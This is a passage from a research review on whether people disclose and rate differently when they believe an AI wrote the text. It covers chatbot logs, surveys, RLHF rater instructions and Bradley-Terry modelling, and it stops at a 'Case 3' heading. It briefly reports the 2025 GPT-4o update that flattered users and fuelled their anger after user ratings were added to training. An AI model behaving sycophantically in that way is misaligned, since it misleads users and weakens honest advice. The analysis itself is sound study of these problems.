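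Opposite effects could also cancel out in the average. People were less afraid of being judged by the virtual interviewer when they believed a computer controlled it, but in the study Dolan describes, people wrote more to the chatbot introduced as Sam. Large opposite effects are unlikely, however, because they would make results vary more between studies than they do here. If the true effect were +0.16 in half of all settings and −0.16 in the other half, the average would be zero and I² would be about 45%, as it is here. With effects of +0.5 and −0.5, I² would be nearly 90%. But I² is a rough estimate with only nine studies, and the variation between them could be chance (p = 0.11).

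Because that variation was not statistically significant, Zhou and colleagues did not test what might explain it. They did not compare shameful subjects with harmless ones, although the evaluation-concern account predicts a difference between them. They also included only healthy adults, whereas the older survey experiments found that the computer's advantage was especially large among medical and psychiatric patients. Self-disclosure is also a broad category, and measures of it, such as word counts and judgments of intimacy, can give opposite results.

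The zero also reflects differences between partners other than what participants believed about them. *Comparing Self-Disclosure Themes and Semantics to a Human, a Robot* draws on three experiments, with 26, 27 and 61 participants, in which the same people answered questions from a person, a small humanoid robot and a Google smart speaker. Scripts kept the questions consistent, but a participant may say little to the speaker because it has no face, whatever he believes about its mind. Zhou and colleagues' inclusion rules admit such comparisons. A difference in bodies could therefore hide an opposite effect of belief, or produce an apparent effect where belief has none.

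The more recent *Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* combines 21 studies to examine which factors increase disclosure to an AI, so it still leaves open whether people would have told a human more.

The single studies conflict with the pooled result less than they seem to. The clearest result from the virtual interviewer was about fear of judgment, and that fear may fall without people revealing more. Kleinert's students wrote somewhat more than 0.2 standard deviations less to a supposed AI. That difference is just outside Zhou and colleagues' interval, but with 334 participants the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about −0.45. A true effect of −0.1 on how much people say would fit both Kleinert's result and the pooled one.

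## Records and surveys of ordinary chatbot use

Everyone in the pooled experiments knew that a researcher would see what they said or did. People who type to a chatbot at home usually don't have a researcher in mind, and nobody has misled them about their partner. Researchers study these conversations by collecting donated chats, analysing public collections and surveying people about what they confide. None of these methods includes a comparison group of people who talk to a human about the same things, so researchers can learn what people reveal to a chatbot but not whether those people would have told a person less.

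### Stated motives and donated chats

Character.AI users talk to invented characters, such as a film hero, a boyfriend or a therapist. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the service. Of these, 237 also donated chats, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

When people had to name one main reason for using the characters, only 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their relationship with their favourite character in their own words, and 92.9% of the donors had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

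Zhang and colleagues conclude that companionship is more common than people's explicit reports suggest. But the three figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that people misreported their motives. A woman who uses the site mainly for fun and thinks of one character as a friend would answer both questions truthfully. The last figure also depends on how many sessions each person donated, about 20 on average. Even if just one session in eight involved companionship, and these sessions were spread at random, about 93% of donors would have at least one. The true share was probably higher, since 80.3% of sessions included a search for emotional or social support and 68.0% included romantic or intimate role-play.

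Role-play makes self-disclosure hard to recognise, because a message like "I haven't slept since my brother died" could be about the user or a character they are playing. Some messages do look personal, such as one from a user who recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress, 18.0% with suicidal thoughts and 17.5% with substance use.

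Donated chats have an advantage over laboratory conversations because users mostly wrote them before any researcher asked for them. But donors chose which chats to hand over and could easily leave out whatever embarrassed them most. About four in five of the people surveyed donated none, despite a $20 bonus.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) resurveyed 439 Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the share who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%. This doesn't fit Heyselaar's suggestion that people stop responding socially to a machine once it is no longer new. However, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, presumably including those who had grown bored.

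### Personal details in chat logs

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first detailed studies of what people reveal to chatbots. It used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, whose creators gave people free access to the models if they agreed to share their chats. Software flagged names or other identifying details in most of the messages, but it also counted company names and fictional characters, and sometimes mistook computer code for web addresses. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 look for sensitive topics, such as drug habits and sexual preferences.

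WildChat's users may not behave like other people. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, object that the users knew their chats would be shared, which could have made them more careful. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect the opposite bias, because WildChat required no account and so may have attracted people who wanted to keep an erotic story or a forbidden request off their own ChatGPT account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that a few very active users produced much of the collection, and that nobody knows who the users are.

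Karnam and colleagues avoided the first problem by using European data protection law, which lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. They paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries to obtain and donate their ChatGPT histories. The histories contained about 138,000 conversations, some from as early as December 2022. All the donors were regular users, with at least 100 conversations each.

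Two other studies analysed chat logs from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) looked for 20 kinds of personal information, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) looked for health information. The studies may have included some of the same people, so their results may not be independent.

| | What the researchers counted | How often they found it |
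|---|---|---|
| **WildChat** | Names and other identifying details | Over 70% of queries |
| **WildChat** | Sensitive topics | Almost 15% of queries |
| **300 donated ChatGPT histories** | Personal data as European law defines it | 35% of conversations |
| **1.2 million messages, four countries** | 20 kinds of personal information | 34.5% of messages |
| **179,000 conversations, four countries** | Personal health information | About 21% of conversations |

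The definitions explain much of the difference between the rows. The figures are also rough, because language models did most of the labelling. When the researchers checked a sample from the donated histories, only 79% of the model's labels for personal data were right.

Personal data in the donated histories most often concerned locations, family and friends, and health, and little of it was confessional. People often mention such things because the answer depends on them. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, users regularly gave their age, gender and occupation when they wanted advice on health or fitness. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) reports that students tended to disclose sensitive details if they thought the chatbot needed them. One student was pleased that removing his details had not affected an answer, because he did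 not want to give up accuracy for privacy.

Needing help with a task is a simpler explanation for many disclosures than freedom from judgment. A man who drinks a bottle of wine every evening might tell a chatbot because he wants to know whether he can take a sleeping pill, and he might tell a pharmacist for the same reason. Details that serve no task are better evidence that people use the chatbot as a confidant. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a student who felt overwhelmed by work described typing "a long brain dump to feel like I'm telling someone". The student had shared fears with ChatGPT that would be hard to share even with a close friend.

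The donated histories also show people treating ChatGPT more socially over time. In May 2024, when OpenAI released its GPT-4o model, about 40% of the participants used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month. By mid-2025 nearly 70% did, though such exchanges still made up only about 9% of the average participant's use. A change in belief is unlikely to explain the increase, since participants knew throughout that ChatGPT was a program. But from mid-2024 the share of its messages with humanlike features, such as "I am glad", rose from 30% to around 60%, and it gained a voice. The increase in social use is roughly what Blascovich's threshold model predicts when a machine behaves more realistically. However, growing familiarity could have had the same effect, and no group of users kept the old model for comparison.

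### What people say they confide

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,000 Americans who used AI for social or emotional purposes, a group that makes up 27% of adult internet users. Elon University paid for the survey. Of these users, 39% said they told AI things they would not tell other people. If nobody outside this group did so, they would be about one in ten adult internet users.

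DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports that 32% of AI users in general had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. A woman who asked ChatGPT about a rash without telling her mother might say yes, even if she had shown it to her husband. In one place the company describes such answers from parents as things they had "never shared with another person", a much stronger claim. DuckDuckGo sells privacy tools and offers its own AI chat, so it gains if people worry about what they have told its competitors.

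Young people may confide in AI more. 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, describes a recruitment company's poll of 1,110 young Korean job seekers. In the poll, 70% said they had told an AI about their worries or private feelings. Asked whom they turned to first with a problem, 31% named friends, 26% AI and 18% family.

Surveys and logs give different impressions partly because surveys count users and logs count conversations. Of the 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories, 45% said they used it for medical advice, but health was the topic of only 10.1% of their conversations, possibly because many of them asked about it only occasionally. The findings on sexual content are harder to reconcile. Only 9% of the users in Elon's survey said they had ever used AI for sexual chat or role-play, yet romantic and intimate role-play was common in the Character.AI chats, and many of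 WildChat's story requests were sexually explicit. People may under-report such use even on an anonymous web form. Character.AI and WildChat probably also attract more people who want sexual content, and a few of them may make most of the story requests.

The Elon survey also asked how often people felt judged after using AI, and 58% said never. If freedom from judgment is what makes people confide, those who confide most should feel judged least. The published tables allow a rough check:

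| | Tell AI things they would not tell people | Never feel judged | Do not trust at all that chats are private |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low use of AI** | 14% | 59% | 45% |
| **Moderate use** | 34% | 59% | 24% |
| **High use** | 53% | 57% | 13% |
| **Aged 18 to 44** | 45% | 54% | 18% |
| **Aged 45 and over** | 28% | 67% | 30% |

Heavy users were almost four times as likely as light users to confide, but the two groups were about equally likely never to feel judged. Younger people confided more than older people and also felt judged more often. These results count against the simplest version of the evaluation-concern account, but not decisively. Confiding could itself make people feel judged occasionally, since someone who tells a chatbot about an affair reveals more that could be judged than someone who asks for a recipe. The pattern might also differ among individuals within each group, because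 the table only compares groups.

Some people still keep up a pretence with chatbots. Although 73% of respondents agreed that they were open and honest with AI, 26% agreed that they sometimes said things because they thought the AI expected it, as did 41% of heavy users. The patients in Vardoulakis's study, who gave a virtual human increasingly flattering accounts of themselves, may have been doing something similar.

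### Who might be reading

People may read a chatbot conversation later, because companies keep chats, may let staff review them, and may have to give them to a court. On the evaluation-concern account, a user who expects this should reveal less, because an employee might judge them, which the program cannot do. The effect might be weaker than in Gratch and colleagues' interviews, because the reader is a stranger who may never look at the chat and isn't reacting as the user types. In that respect, a chat resembles the survey answers sealed in an envelope.

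Users hold mixed beliefs about how private their chats are. In the Elon survey, 31% trusted completely or quite a lot that their chats were private, 43% trusted this somewhat or a little, and 22% did not trust it at all. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 53% of respondents did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that the police or a court could demand them. Some people may therefore feel unobserved only because they are misinformed, and might confide less if they learned the facts.

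The last column of the table above fits this prediction. Groups that distrust the privacy of their chats also confide much less. But heavy use could lead to trust rather than result from it, since someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year without trouble may stop worrying. The survey question is also so broad that a person who distrusts a chatbot's privacy may be thinking of hackers or advertisers, whose attention might not make her feel judged.

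Other evidence suggests that the belief often doesn't stop people from disclosing private information. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) finds that people's stated wishes for privacy conflict with what they disclose to chatbots. WildChat's users had agreed to let strangers read their conversations, and some still wrote about their drug use or their loneliness. However, they were anonymous, whereas a ChatGPT account is usually linked to an email address. They may also have forgotten the agreement by the time they started typing. As Mireshghallah and colleagues point out, it is impossible to tell from the logs whether users thought they were addressing the program, the company or the researchers.

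Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from further logs. They would give everyone the same chatbot and the same questions about alcohol, sex and money, and randomly assign each person one of two notices above the text box. One would say that only software processes the conversation, and the other that an employee may read it. If people admitted less under the second notice, that would show that the sense of privacy with a chatbot depends on believing that no human is behind it. The notices would have to be true, which researchers could arrange by running their own chatbot.

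### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Unlike paid raters, who work from instructions, ChatGPT's users click thumbs up or thumbs down only when they feel like it. The ratings therefore reflect who chooses to click as well as how good the replies are. If 900 of 1,000 replies please their readers and 100 don't, and 1% of the pleased readers and 5% of the others click, the company receives nine thumbs up and five thumbs down. More than a third of its ratings are then negative, although only a tenth of the replies displeased their readers.

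Frequent users have more chances to rate replies, and they think better of AI. In Elon's survey, 44% of heavy users strongly agreed that AI gave them good advice, compared with 10% of light users. Even if everyone rated the same fraction of replies, most ratings would come from enthusiasts. Donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* could earn an extra dollar by sharing a list of the replies they had rated. Such lists could show how rarely each person rates replies, and whether people rate a reply about a divorce the same way as one about a spreadsheet.

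The best-known case of such ratings going wrong is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said it believed that adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

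OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and people who tried it in a small comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, its account cannot show how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

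The episode still suggests that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies even when every user knows that a program wrote them. Readers in the labelling experiments discounted a chatbot's sympathy because they doubted that it felt anything, but that doubt may matter less for praise. A man who asks whether to leave his job may not care whether the chatbot sincerely admires his plan, so long as it tells him that the plan is good.

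People can also dislike flattery in general but still give a flattering reply a good rating. A year after the withdrawal, 35% of the users in Elon's survey said that AI sometimes seemed to agree with them too much. Users give a thumbs up based on how one reply feels when it arrives, whereas the survey respondents were looking back over many replies, including advice that may since have turned out badly.

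## What raters are told when preference data are collected

ChatGPT users rate its replies without instructions, but paid and volunteer raters who produce preference data usually get some. Researchers have published many of these instructions with their datasets. The instructions show what raters could have learned about the responses and about how developers would use their judgments.

The instructions given to raters do not show what the raters believed. Many participants in Gratch and colleagues' interviews later contradicted what the experimenter had told them about their partner. Only one of the projects described here asked raters anything about who seemed to have written a response.

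### Who wrote the responses

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, the forerunners of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each request. In the main instructions they published, the researchers did not tell raters that language models had produced the responses, describing them only as "several text outputs, intended to help the user with their task". For borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant", which could be a person or a program.

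Those instructions come from the final evaluation of the models. Ouyang and colleagues did not print the instructions for producing the training data, and report only that raters were to put helpfulness before truthfulness and harmlessness. In a separate task on toxic language, they did tell raters that "our AI models" were being tested. The contractors also wrote example answers for the models to imitate. It is unknown whether any of them thought they were ranking human answers.

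Other developers were more explicit that the partner was an AI. Anthropic told workers that they would be talking to an AI assistant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, asked raters of Sparrow, a chatbot that could look things up on the internet, "Should the AI search the internet to support its response?" (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people signed up to give feedback on "AI language models", which the consent form defined as computer programs that generate text.

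Visitors to Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, also know that they are comparing machines. According to Arena's *FAQ*, two anonymous models answer a visitor's request, the visitor votes for one, and the site then reveals their names. Visitors can instead choose two models by name and compare them, but only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official ranking. Hiding the names prevents people from voting for a favourite company, though some may think they recognise a model by its style. It doesn't remove the effects of knowing that both answers come from an AI.

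### When a person may have written one of the answers

In the OpenAssistant project, volunteers wrote most of the assistant's replies. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) collected 161,443 messages from more than 13,500 volunteers, who also rated and ranked one another's work. About 5% of the messages were synthetic. The ranking guidelines contain nothing about who wrote a reply.

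The volunteers had to write as if they were a machine. They had to warn anyone who asked about medicine or law that the assistant, as a language model, could be wrong, and tell anyone who insisted on hearing its opinion that it had none. Volunteers judging these replies were therefore reading a person's words written as a program's. Well-ranked replies earned their writers points on a public leaderboard, so some raters may have been lenient out of kindness to the writer rather than politeness to a machine.

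Anthropic's data contain some human writing too. In the later stages, Bai and colleagues let some workers edit a model's reply, and recorded the edited version as better than the original. These workers knew who had written what because they had made the edits. Such pairs made up less than 10% of the data collected in those stages. In a separate evaluation, workers compared the model's responses with those of professional writers and preferred the model's about 57% of the time. In summarizing this result, the researchers do not mention whether the workers knew that people had written half of the responses.

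*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) comes closest to measuring what raters thought about who wrote each answer. It had 100 university students each compare pairs of answers to a question, one from an AI and one from a real user of an online discussion platform, without telling them which was which. Students were asked which answer looked more like a real user's and which they would rather like or endorse. Both questions appeared on the same page, but the instructions told students to treat them as separate judgments.

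Even so, the first question may have made students think about authorship when they answered the second, and the study can't show how they would have chosen if the first question hadn't been asked. An answer can also look unlike a typical forum post without making anyone think a machine wrote it, so the first question measures belief only roughly. A rater who thinks a person wrote one answer and a machine wrote the other may judge them by different standards, and a reward model would learn from the resulting choice.

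### What an AI may say about itself

Some developers want raters to take into account that the assistant is a machine. Bai and colleagues gave their workers an example in which someone asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. One reply recommends introducing them slowly and in a controlled way, and the instructions call it good. Another gives the same advice but attributes it to the assistant's son Cody, supposedly the expert in a family with three cats and two dogs. The instructions call this reply misleading because an AI has no pets or son. They add that the assistant may show empathy, as long as it does not claim a life of its own.

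DeepMind's rules for Sparrow were stricter and barred the chatbot from claiming to have "preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs". Raters judged that it had broken this rule in 41% of 4,302 ratings, the highest rate for any of the 23 rules. Many of the raters had been trying to make the chatbot break the rule, so the rate does not describe ordinary use.

Under such instructions, a rater who marks down "I feel for you" is doing what the developer asked. Readers in the labelling experiments discounted such sympathy without being told to, so it is impossible to tell from the finished data whether a rater gave a low mark out of distaste or to follow the rule. Developers who want an honest machine would also not want to remove this part of the label effect, since a program can be making a false claim when it uses a sentence that would be true from a person.

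PRISM's participants had no guidelines on what made a good response. They gave lower scores to responses containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", although refusals to answer lowered scores more. Participants may have disliked the reminder that they were talking to a machine, or only the lack of an opinion. Kirk and colleagues found that these phrases and other features, such as length and layout, together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

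### Their own conversation or somebody else's

Anthropic's workers, PRISM's participants and Arena's visitors judge replies to messages they wrote themselves. InstructGPT's raters mostly read requests from OpenAI's customers and had to infer what those customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have misread the customers' intentions. If a customer asks for help with a letter to her estranged sister, a rater can judge only whether the draft seems suitable, while the customer knows whether it sounds like her and whether she could bring herself to send it.

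Sparrow's preference raters read conversations in which a language model wrote both the user's lines and the chatbot's, so any personal detail the user mentioned, such as a divorce, did not come from a real person. At each turn, including the user's, the rater picked the best of several possible continuations. Glaese and colleagues don't report whether they told raters that the user was also a machine.

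Labeling a sympathetic reply as human-written tended to raise ratings more among people who received a reply to their own troubles than among people who imagined someone else's. Raters who only read such replies may therefore care less than real users do that the sympathy comes from an AI.

Raters who hold their own conversations may not be typical users. At one stage, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of Anthropic's data. The researchers encouraged variety and suggested things to try, such as asking the model whether it had a family. A worker who described a personal crisis might have been testing how the assistant would react.

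Ratings in a live conversation also affect how it continues. Anthropic's workers continued with the reply they had chosen, and PRISM's participants continued with the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues admit that some participants may have given a "bad" model the top score because an offensive or controversial partner was more interesting to talk to. Such a score would reflect the participant's curiosity more than the quality of the response.

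*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India first ranked responses to requests the researchers had prepared, then wrote their own requests and ranked the responses to those. Researchers could use the dataset to compare how the same person judges responses to each kind of request, but because everyone did the tasks in the same order, practice or boredom could explain part of any difference.

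### What raters know about training

Anthropic's workers knew that their choices would teach the model. If both replies had serious problems, they were told to choose a button near the middle of the scale, to "avoid teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior". Bai and colleagues then excluded comparisons with the weakest level of preference from the data. OpenAssistant's volunteers read that "each label can help the model improve". Of the 270 who answered a survey, 81% agreed that the website made clear how to contribute to the training data.

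The InstructGPT paper does not report what the raters were told about the purpose of their rankings. Ouyang and colleagues trained these contractors for the work and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The paper does report that customers whose requests OpenAI used had seen recurring notices that their data could train future models.

PRISM's consent form mentions research, publications and a public release of the data, but not training. It invited participants to read the details "if you wish to", and anyone who skipped them would have missed even this information. The licence lets others use the data to develop AI systems, and *PRISM-X* (2026) has since done so, adapting models to individual users. Researchers who release a dataset can't warn participants of every later use, so the ratings may train models that the raters didn't anticipate.

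Arena tells visitors who read its website that it shares conversations with companies, some of which test unreleased models there under codenames, and that visitors' votes can influence "which models move forward". In an earlier message to its users, LMArena wrote that these companies were learning from users' feedback, including "what tone feels more human". LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, had published a policy under which a company testing an unreleased model could receive the model's rating and a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Visitors who vote out of curiosity may not realise that their votes can affect a company's product.

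These differences could affect the data, because people in Treiman and colleagues' experiments chose differently when they believed they were training an AI. None of the datasets includes raters who did the same task without being told this.

### The protocols side by side

The table also includes *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared pairs of responses and chose the one they would prefer to receive. "Not stated" means that the published description of the rating task omits the information. The researchers may still have given it to the raters.

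| | What raters learned about who wrote the responses | Conversed or read | Told that their judgments would train a model | Who asked for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **InstructGPT** | "Text outputs", with no author named | Read | Not stated | OpenAI, on a labelling page |
| **Anthropic's data** | An AI assistant | Conversed | Yes | Anthropic, in the chat window |
| **Sparrow** | An AI | Read for preferences, conversed to test rules | Not stated | DeepMind, on a rating page |
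| **OpenAssistant** | Not stated in the ranking guidelines (mostly volunteers) | Read | Yes | The project's website |
| **PRISM** | AI language models | Conversed | Told of research and public release only | University researchers, in the chat window |
| **Community Alignment** | A model | Read, then conversed | Told of a "high-quality dataset" | Researchers, through a labelling platform |
| ***Too Good to Be Real?*** | Not told which answer was the AI's | Read | Not stated | Researchers, on a form |
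| ***Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*** | Not stated | Read | Not stated | Researchers, on a form |
| **Arena** | Two AI models with hidden names | Conversed | Told that votes influence companies' models | The Arena website |

Most of these protocols come from research projects or companies' early assistants, so they are a poor guide to what companies now tell the raters who help train commercial models.

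Unlike the tutoring computer in the classic politeness experiment, the chatbots in these projects did not ask for ratings themselves. Raters may still care what the people behind the project think. When Glaese and colleagues asked people to provoke Sparrow into breaking its rules, some left comments explaining that their messages did not reflect their real beliefs, and one felt bad about having said negative things. The researchers then changed the instructions to reassure raters that the team understood this. These raters were evidently thinking of human readers, since they had no need to defend their character to a program.

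### Raters who ask an AI

A rater can also paste two responses into a chatbot and submit its choice. The dataset would then record the chatbot's choice as a human preference, and the rater's belief about who or what wrote the responses would affect the result only if the rater overruled the chatbot.

Researchers have tried harder to catch AI-written text than AI-made judgments. Kilcher and colleagues banned volunteers who pasted in ChatGPT's answers and deleted messages containing phrases such as "as a large language model". They concede that some such text probably remained. The filter could also have deleted messages that volunteers wrote themselves, since the guidelines required them to give warnings in the voice of a language model. PRISM's organisers told participants that they would not be paid if they used a language model to write their answers. The organisers inspected 100 of the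 texts by hand and judged none to be machine-written. These checks rely on the wording of a text, so they cannot detect whether a rater used a model to choose between responses.

Some raters get an AI's suggestion as part of the job. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied annotators who corrected AI-proposed labels in a task with objectively right answers. Those who viewed AI more favourably left more of its mistakes uncorrected, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. More than half of the annotators did not answer the survey about their attitudes, so the pattern may not hold for everyone. If it extends to preference data, raters who like AI would submit more of a model's judgments as their own.

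Developers also openly use language models as judges. Lambert reproduces well-known instructions for such a judge to compare responses from "two AI assistants" without favouring certain names. These instructions state more plainly who wrote the responses than the published InstructGPT instructions did for OpenAI's raters.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have randomly varied what real preference raters are told about who wrote the responses. The labelling experiments varied this, but their participants were not producing training data. Ghafouri and colleagues propose checking raters' judgments by repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. They did not try changing the stated author, though their tests could easily include it.

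Such a study would have to allow for how often raters change their minds when nothing else changes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who chose one of the two responses 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would be about this consistent, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If researchers told raters on Monday that a person had written the responses and on Thursday that an AI had, about a third of the choices might change even if the label had no effect. For comparison, they would need a second group that received the same instructions on both days.

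## Which effects of belief survive into a trained model

Readers rate a message of sympathy as less empathic when they think a chatbot wrote it. Even if raters react the same way, training often won't make chatbots less sympathetic, because most preference data record only which of two replies a rater preferred. A rater who thinks equally less of both replies will still prefer the same one. The effect on the trained model therefore depends on whether a belief changes the rater's opinion of both replies equally or favours one of them.

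### How choices become scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each reply a score, s, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. Two replies with equal scores each win 50% of the time. A lead of 0.4 gives A a 60% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

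*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that each rater sees a reply's value with some personal bias and picks whichever reply seems better. The choices follow the formula if the biases are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve.

Developers use the formula in reverse to work out scores from choices. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With thousands of pairs, they adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The choices determine only the differences between scores, since adding 5 to every score would not change any probability.

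To include partner belief, we can write each score as s = q + b, where q is the score for the text itself and b is what the rater adds or subtracts because of who they think wrote it. A's lead over B is then (q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B), so beliefs affect the lead only if b_A and b_B differ.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's judgments but is not given to the reward model. The rater's belief is an example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the Bradley-Terry model assumes there are no such rater effects, and that real data often violate the model's assumptions. A belief that many raters share could violate them, because it can push all their choices in the same direction.

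The numbers in the four cases below are illustrations, not measurements.

### Case 1: a penalty on everything an AI writes

Suppose A's text is better than B's by 0.4, and raters take 0.5 off anything they think an AI wrote. If they know an AI wrote both replies, the penalties cancel, so A's lead is still 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.4 and A still wins 60% of the time. The penalty can vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for both replies to a given prompt.

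If raters think a person wrote B, only A loses the 0.5, which has the same effect as adding 0.5 to B. A's lead becomes 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, and raters prefer A only 47.5% of the time. The reward model would learn to score B higher, even though it is the worse text.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, tested how labels affect choices of this kind. Online workers compared a text by a person with one by an AI and chose the more readable paragraph, the clearer news summary or the more persuasive argument. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The table shows how often they chose the text a person had actually written. The last column gives the human label's advantage over the AI label on the Bradley-Terry scale, calculated from the two labelled conditions.

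| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Advantage of the human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rephrased paragraphs** | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 0.69 |
| **News summaries** | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 0.81 |
| **Persuasive texts** | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 0.67 |

For the rephrased paragraphs, 64.8% corresponds to a lead of 0.61 for the human text and 31.6% to a lead of −0.77. The correct label raises the human text's lead by as much as the swapped label lowers it, so the label's effect is half the gap between the two leads, or 0.69. All three values are larger than the 0.5 in the illustration. They may overstate the effect in ordinary rating work, because two opposite labels side by side invite people to compare the authors as well as the texts.

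Zhu and colleagues warn that this preference could affect RLHF. The warning applies to pairs of texts in which raters think a person wrote one. Some of the data used to train early assistants included replies that people had written or edited, but many projects tell raters that AI models wrote everything.

Raters who aren't told who wrote the replies may guess. Guesses unrelated to the text barely change the overall win rate. If half of the raters give the 0.5 bonus to A and half give it to B, A wins 71% of the time in the first group and 47.5% in the second. The average is 59.3%, close to the 60% A would get without any bonus.

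Raters' guesses about who wrote a text do harm when they are based on the same features. If raters take a spelling mistake or an anecdote about a dog as a sign of a human author, they will choose texts with these features more often, and the reward model will learn to favour them. Developers would then be training the chatbot to sound like a person.

This can happen even if the raters guess wrong. Zhu and colleagues asked the workers who saw no labels to guess which text a person had written, and on two of the three tasks the workers were right only half the time. They could still have agreed with one another about what human writing looks like.

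### Case 2: a change in what counts

A belief can also change how much a quality matters to the rater. Suppose there are two replies to someone who cannot sleep, and reply A is one unit warmer while reply B is 0.45 units more informative. If informativeness has a weight of 1 and warmth has a weight of 0.6, A leads by 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 and wins 54% of the time. If raters care less about warmth from a machine and give it a weight of 0.3 instead, A trails by 0.15 and wins 46% of the time.

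This effect does not cancel out, even when every rater knows that an AI wrote both replies. The reward model would learn to prefer the informative reply, and the data would not show that the raters might have chosen the warm one if the replies had come from a person.

The experiments on labels support this case less than they seem to. Reis and colleagues found that an AI label lowered ratings of empathy (d = 0.27) but not of comprehensibility. However, if the label lowers the perceived empathy of every reply by the same amount, the effect cancels out when two AI replies are compared. The second case requires the label to lower the rating of a warm reply more than that of a plain one.

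No experiment appears to have shown that raters choose differently between two AI replies because they know an AI wrote them. Rubin and colleagues found that the gap in ratings between replies labelled as human and as AI came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This may point to such an effect, but their participants rated one reply at a time.

There is some evidence that people can apply the same values differently when they choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short drives in a simple game where each move lost a point, each coin earned a point and reaching the goal earned 50. One drive might have collected more points so far while another had made better decisions. Without changing the points, the researchers changed which drives people preferred by training them to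 compare drives in a particular way and, in some settings, just by rewording the question. The game is very different from a conversation about insomnia, but the result shows that a change in recorded preferences need not mean that people want something different.

### Case 3: ratings on a scale

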